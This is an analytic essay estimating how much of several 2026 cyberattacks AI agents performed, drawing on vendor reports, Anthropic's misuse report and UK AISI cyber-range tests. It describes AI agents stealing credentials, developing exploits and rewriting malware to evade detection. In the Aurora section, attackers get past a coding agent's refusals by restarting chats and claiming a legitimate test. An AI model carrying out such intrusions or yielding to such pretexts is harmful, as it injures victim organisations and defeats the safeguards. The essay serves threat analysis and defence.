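Hours of human work give a rough measure of AI's share. Unit 42 estimated that human teams would normally need about two weeks. If that means one person working 80 hours, and the attacker worked for all ten hours, AI replaced 70 of 80 hours, or about 88%. If it means four people working 80 hours each, AI replaced 310 of 320 hours, or about 97%.

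Those figures exclude preparation time. If the attacker had spent another 40 hours setting up the agents, the first figure would fall to 38% and the second to 84%, although an attacker can reuse the same agents on the next victim. The two-week figure is also an estimate from a company that sells protection against AI-driven attacks. Still, AI clearly did most of the work once the attacker was inside.

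A smaller case suggests the same. The security company Zero Hunt reports that on 10 May 2026, another security company, Sysdig, observed an attacker entering through a known flaw in a data analysis program. From then on, an AI agent seems to have done everything. It collected cloud passwords, used them to obtain a key to an internal server, and copied a database, all in under an hour.

Sysdig concluded from the agent's behaviour that neither a person nor a prepared script was doing the work between those steps. If so, AI completed every stage after the first entry. But Sysdig inferred this from the victim's side, where an operator who was reading along and occasionally giving instructions might be hard to tell from one who was absent.

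### "Nearly all of the work"

The case closest to Skulkin's description is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, broke into a business software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep a user signed in without a password, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

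Anthropic wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work". That could easily mean 90%, but the company gave no count, and it is unclear whether the phrase covers the first break-in or only the theft that followed. The number of tokens doesn't show how much of the work AI did, because an ordinary script can copy 2,100 records as easily as ten.

According to Anthropic, the affiliates typically gave the AI a general goal, such as making use of a stolen password, and the AI examined the target's systems and wrote and ran scripts until it had finished. The affiliates often didn't understand those systems themselves, so the AI was filling gaps in their knowledge while doing most of the work. The two halves of Skulkin's statement could therefore easily describe the same attackers.

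A Russian espionage operation used AI even more broadly but kept people more closely involved. Anthropic called the group GTG-20006, and public reporting links it to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI researched the targets, registered web addresses, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins. It also ran commands inside victims' networks and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

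In the phishing operation, people mainly stepped in to adjust the AI's instructions. They also chose every target, which is why Anthropic placed the group in the middle of its range of autonomy. Some routine jobs, such as renewing stolen login tokens, ran on a schedule without human involvement. AI took part in every stage of the attack, but Anthropic doesn't say how many stages it completed unaided.

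This group also had agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software. If one did, the agents rewrote the software until it went undetected. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI leaves easily detected traces, at least for attackers who have the resources to keep testing.

GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, had AI agents search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock, including while the operators were away. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The operators were more involved during break-ins. The group targeted about 50 organisations, but Anthropic describes only a few successful intrusions, including one at an education company and one at a retailer.

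The agents therefore seem to have been most independent where mistakes did little harm. A failed experiment in the group's own laboratory wastes some computing time, while a clumsy command inside a victim's network can end the operation. This may also be why the operators of the 2025 Chinese campaign, which Anthropic described in its November report that year, approved break-ins themselves.

Two other operations were close to the autonomous end of Anthropic's range, with very different results. In one, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks. AI agents did much of the reconnaissance and code review, and Claude helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the widely used website software. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, or one in three, compared with at most about one in seven for the Chinese campaign.

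In the other operation, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a method that had already worked once. The criminal wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed. The criminal also had agents test websites for weaknesses and exploit them without supervision. AI may have done a similar share of the work in both operations, so that share is little help in predicting whether an attack will succeed.

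Anthropic also warned that AI's autonomy in an attack is separate from the harm the attack does. In several of the most serious break-ins in its report, a person directed every step. A careful attacker who uses AI for half the work may do far more damage than a careless one who uses it for nearly all of it.

These cases are the most notable that Anthropic found, and the company says they aren't typical. Its earlier analysis of 832 banned accounts is a better guide to ordinary misuse. The most common use was making attack tools, found in 67.3% of those accounts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). As in 2025, Anthropic saw only what passed through Claude.

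### A coding agent inside ten networks

On 27 August 2026, two security companies published accounts of attacks by Aurora, a ransomware group. Both found a Russian-speaking operator using Cursor, a commercial AI agent for programmers, but their accounts give different impressions of how much the agent did.

Gambit Security had session logs from 8 April to 21 May in which the attackers directed Cursor through hands-on work inside ten organisations, according to OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks*. Reuters reported at least seven confirmed breaches. Satter reported for Reuters that the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was far from the strongest AI available by then.

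The attackers gained initial access themselves and then gave the agent tasks over 28 chat sessions, according to it-daily's *AI coding agent as a tool for real attacks*. The agent scanned networks, set up connections, looked for ways to gain more rights and tried to exploit flaws. It sometimes refused, so the attackers restarted the conversation and repeated that they were conducting a legitimate test.

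eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* reports that many of the agent's commands failed at first, and that the attackers refined their instructions until some worked. The agent did not always reach its objectives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. These attackers supervised the AI much more closely than those in the intrusion Unit 42 investigated.

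CloudSEK (2026) found an Aurora operator's entire home directory on an open server, including the commands the operator had typed, stolen passwords, Cursor chat logs and the ransomware itself. The files covered April to July 2026. The operator had compromised more than twenty organisations in nine countries and gained control of the network, or a working session inside it, at seventeen of them. Four of the victims later appeared on Aurora's leak site, where the group names companies it is extorting.

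In those files, AI was mainly a planning aid. CloudSEK saw the operator use Cursor in the final weeks to draft and reason through attacks, including one complete attack plan in Russian. For most of the remaining work, the operator ran the same tools in the same order against one target after another, using mostly public exploit code and some modules of their own. An operator working this way could probably have broken into many of these organisations without AI.

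The two accounts may concern different people, since ransomware groups often have several affiliates. If they concern the same person, their different starting points can explain why they differ. Gambit started from the AI sessions, so AI appears throughout its account, while CloudSEK started from everything on the operator's server, where the AI sessions were one set of files among many.

An analyst could use CloudSEK's files to make a fairly good count by commands, comparing what the operator typed with what Cursor ran. Neither company seems to have published such a count. Reuters could not establish how far the agent had helped with the break-ins. I can't give a useful estimate without the files, but a share near 90% across all twenty-odd organisations looks unlikely.

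The Aurora operator avoided Russia and other members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. Three months of target lists contained no addresses in those countries. Bi.Zone was therefore unlikely to encounter this operator through its Russian clients, however much AI the operator used.

Other logs better show what a count by commands would look like. In a breach of Mexican government agencies that Gambit disclosed in February 2026, AI ran 5,317 commands in response to 1,088 prompts from the operator, according to *Gambit Security*, a page on a personal wiki. If each prompt counts as one human action and each command as one AI action, AI's share is 83%.

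The same numbers show that the operator supervised the AI closely, giving it a new prompt after about five commands on average. The operator could therefore have been busy throughout the attack even though the AI performed 83% of the counted actions. The count also leaves out any commands the operator typed without AI.

Investigators recovered an even larger record in June 2026, when the company OpenAnalysis obtained more than 1,000 sessions from AI agents that an attacker had copied, complete with their histories, onto hacked servers, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*. OpenAnalysis wrote in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* that the attacker had used Claude Code "to drive most of their attacks". The agents carried out reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft. "Most" is less precise than 90%,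 but it is based on the attacker's own prompts and the agent's record of its actions, which is better evidence than nearly anyone else has had.

### An exploit for an unknown flaw

Finding a flaw unknown to the software's makers used to be among the most specialised jobs in an attack. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first working exploit for such a flaw that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login in a popular server management tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password.

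Criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. Google worked with the maker of the flawed tool to get the flaw fixed, and thinks this may have prevented the attack. So there may have been no victims, and AI's share can't be calculated without a complete attack. At most, AI did nearly all of one stage, preparing a tool for the attack.

Google had high confidence that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence was mainly the script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and a severity rating that the AI had made up. The invented rating is much stronger evidence of AI use than tidy comments, because a human author would have little reason to include one.

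That is good evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also argues that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic, a kind that language models are good at spotting and older automatic tools usually miss. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but good human researchers find such contradictions too.

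Google also examined malicious software that uses AI to choose its next step. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that the security company ESET first identified, sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. A person supplies the goal but doesn't choose the individual actions. If only those actions were counted, AI's share would be close to 100%, though operating a phone's menus is a small part of most attacks.

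Google says attackers most often use models as other users do, for help with research and troubleshooting. This fits Skulkin's remark about gaps in knowledge better than it fits the percentage he gave.

### Tests on simulated networks

In a test, researchers can record everything an AI does and make sure nobody helps it. The AI then does 100% of the work, and the researchers measure how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute runs such tests on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges.

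UK AISI built one of them, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack. People need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Across all ten, it completed an average of 22 steps, or 69%.

In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That version had also become the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

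A small gain in reliability at each step can produce an improvement like this. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right about 96.3% of the time would finish three attempts in ten, and one that got each right about 98.4% of the time would finish six. Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on each other, but the calculation shows why models can go from failing most long attacks to finishing most of them within months.

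These ranges were easier than real networks in some ways. The AI started with network access, and UK AISI included no defenders to notice it and respond. After the April test, the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside.

The institute then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The models found their own route, which removes one of the main objections to earlier tests.

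GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The model could still fail sometimes, but the results would be hard to explain if its true success rate were below about 78%, since a model with that rate would have only a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

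The test still had no security team, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work. Even so, the speed of progress surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Criminals have mostly used weaker AI than this. Anthropic found no cyber operations using its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, and the Aurora attackers used a model from September 2025. The documented attacks are therefore a poor guide to what AI could do by the end of 2026.

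Attackers may soon have better models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and UK AISI found that one such model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was comparable in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model that could solve Zero Energy would arrive during 2027. UK AISI cautions that the earlier gap can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

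### Was full automation out of reach?

Bi.Zone concluded in its June 2026 study that it was. This was already doubtful as a statement about AI in general, because Mythos Preview had completed a whole simulated attack by itself in April. But Bi.Zone was judging the AI that criminals had, and Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview.

Bi.Zone had found that an operator must interpret the AI's output and move the attack to each new phase by hand. But AI agents did both themselves in the intrusion Unit 42 investigated and, if Sysdig read the behaviour correctly, in the one Sysdig observed in May. The ShinyHunters thefts also contradict Bi.Zone's finding, since the operators often did not understand the networks they were stealing from.

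Bi.Zone may still have been right about most attackers in June. Unit 42 disclosed its case in September without dating the intrusion, and Anthropic's cases run through August. The Aurora attackers, who had to rephrase their instructions until something worked, closely match the operators Bi.Zone described, as does the person behind the Mexican breach, who wrote more than a thousand prompts. Google's exploit is also consistent with the study because it automates a single stage.

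None of the criminal cases is fully autonomous. The clearest example of an autonomous attack on a real organisation came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them, but no criminal was involved. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

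People may stay involved in criminal attacks even when AI could carry them out alone. Anthropic found that attackers had kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing what they had stolen and turning it into money. An extortionist has little reason to let an agent decide whom to rob or how much to demand, and a spy's employer will want particular documents. The absence of fully automated crime is therefore weak evidence that AI couldn't carry out a whole attack.

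Bi.Zone's dismissal of the automated platforms on criminal forums looked more dated by the autumn. Most of these platforms were based on open-source tools for authorised security testing, and Anthropic found that two of the groups in its September report had used publicly available tools of this kind. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents that involved such tools.

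The British agency added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed. An organisation that had fixed its known flaws was still much safer than one that hadn't, but it had less time to fix new flaws.
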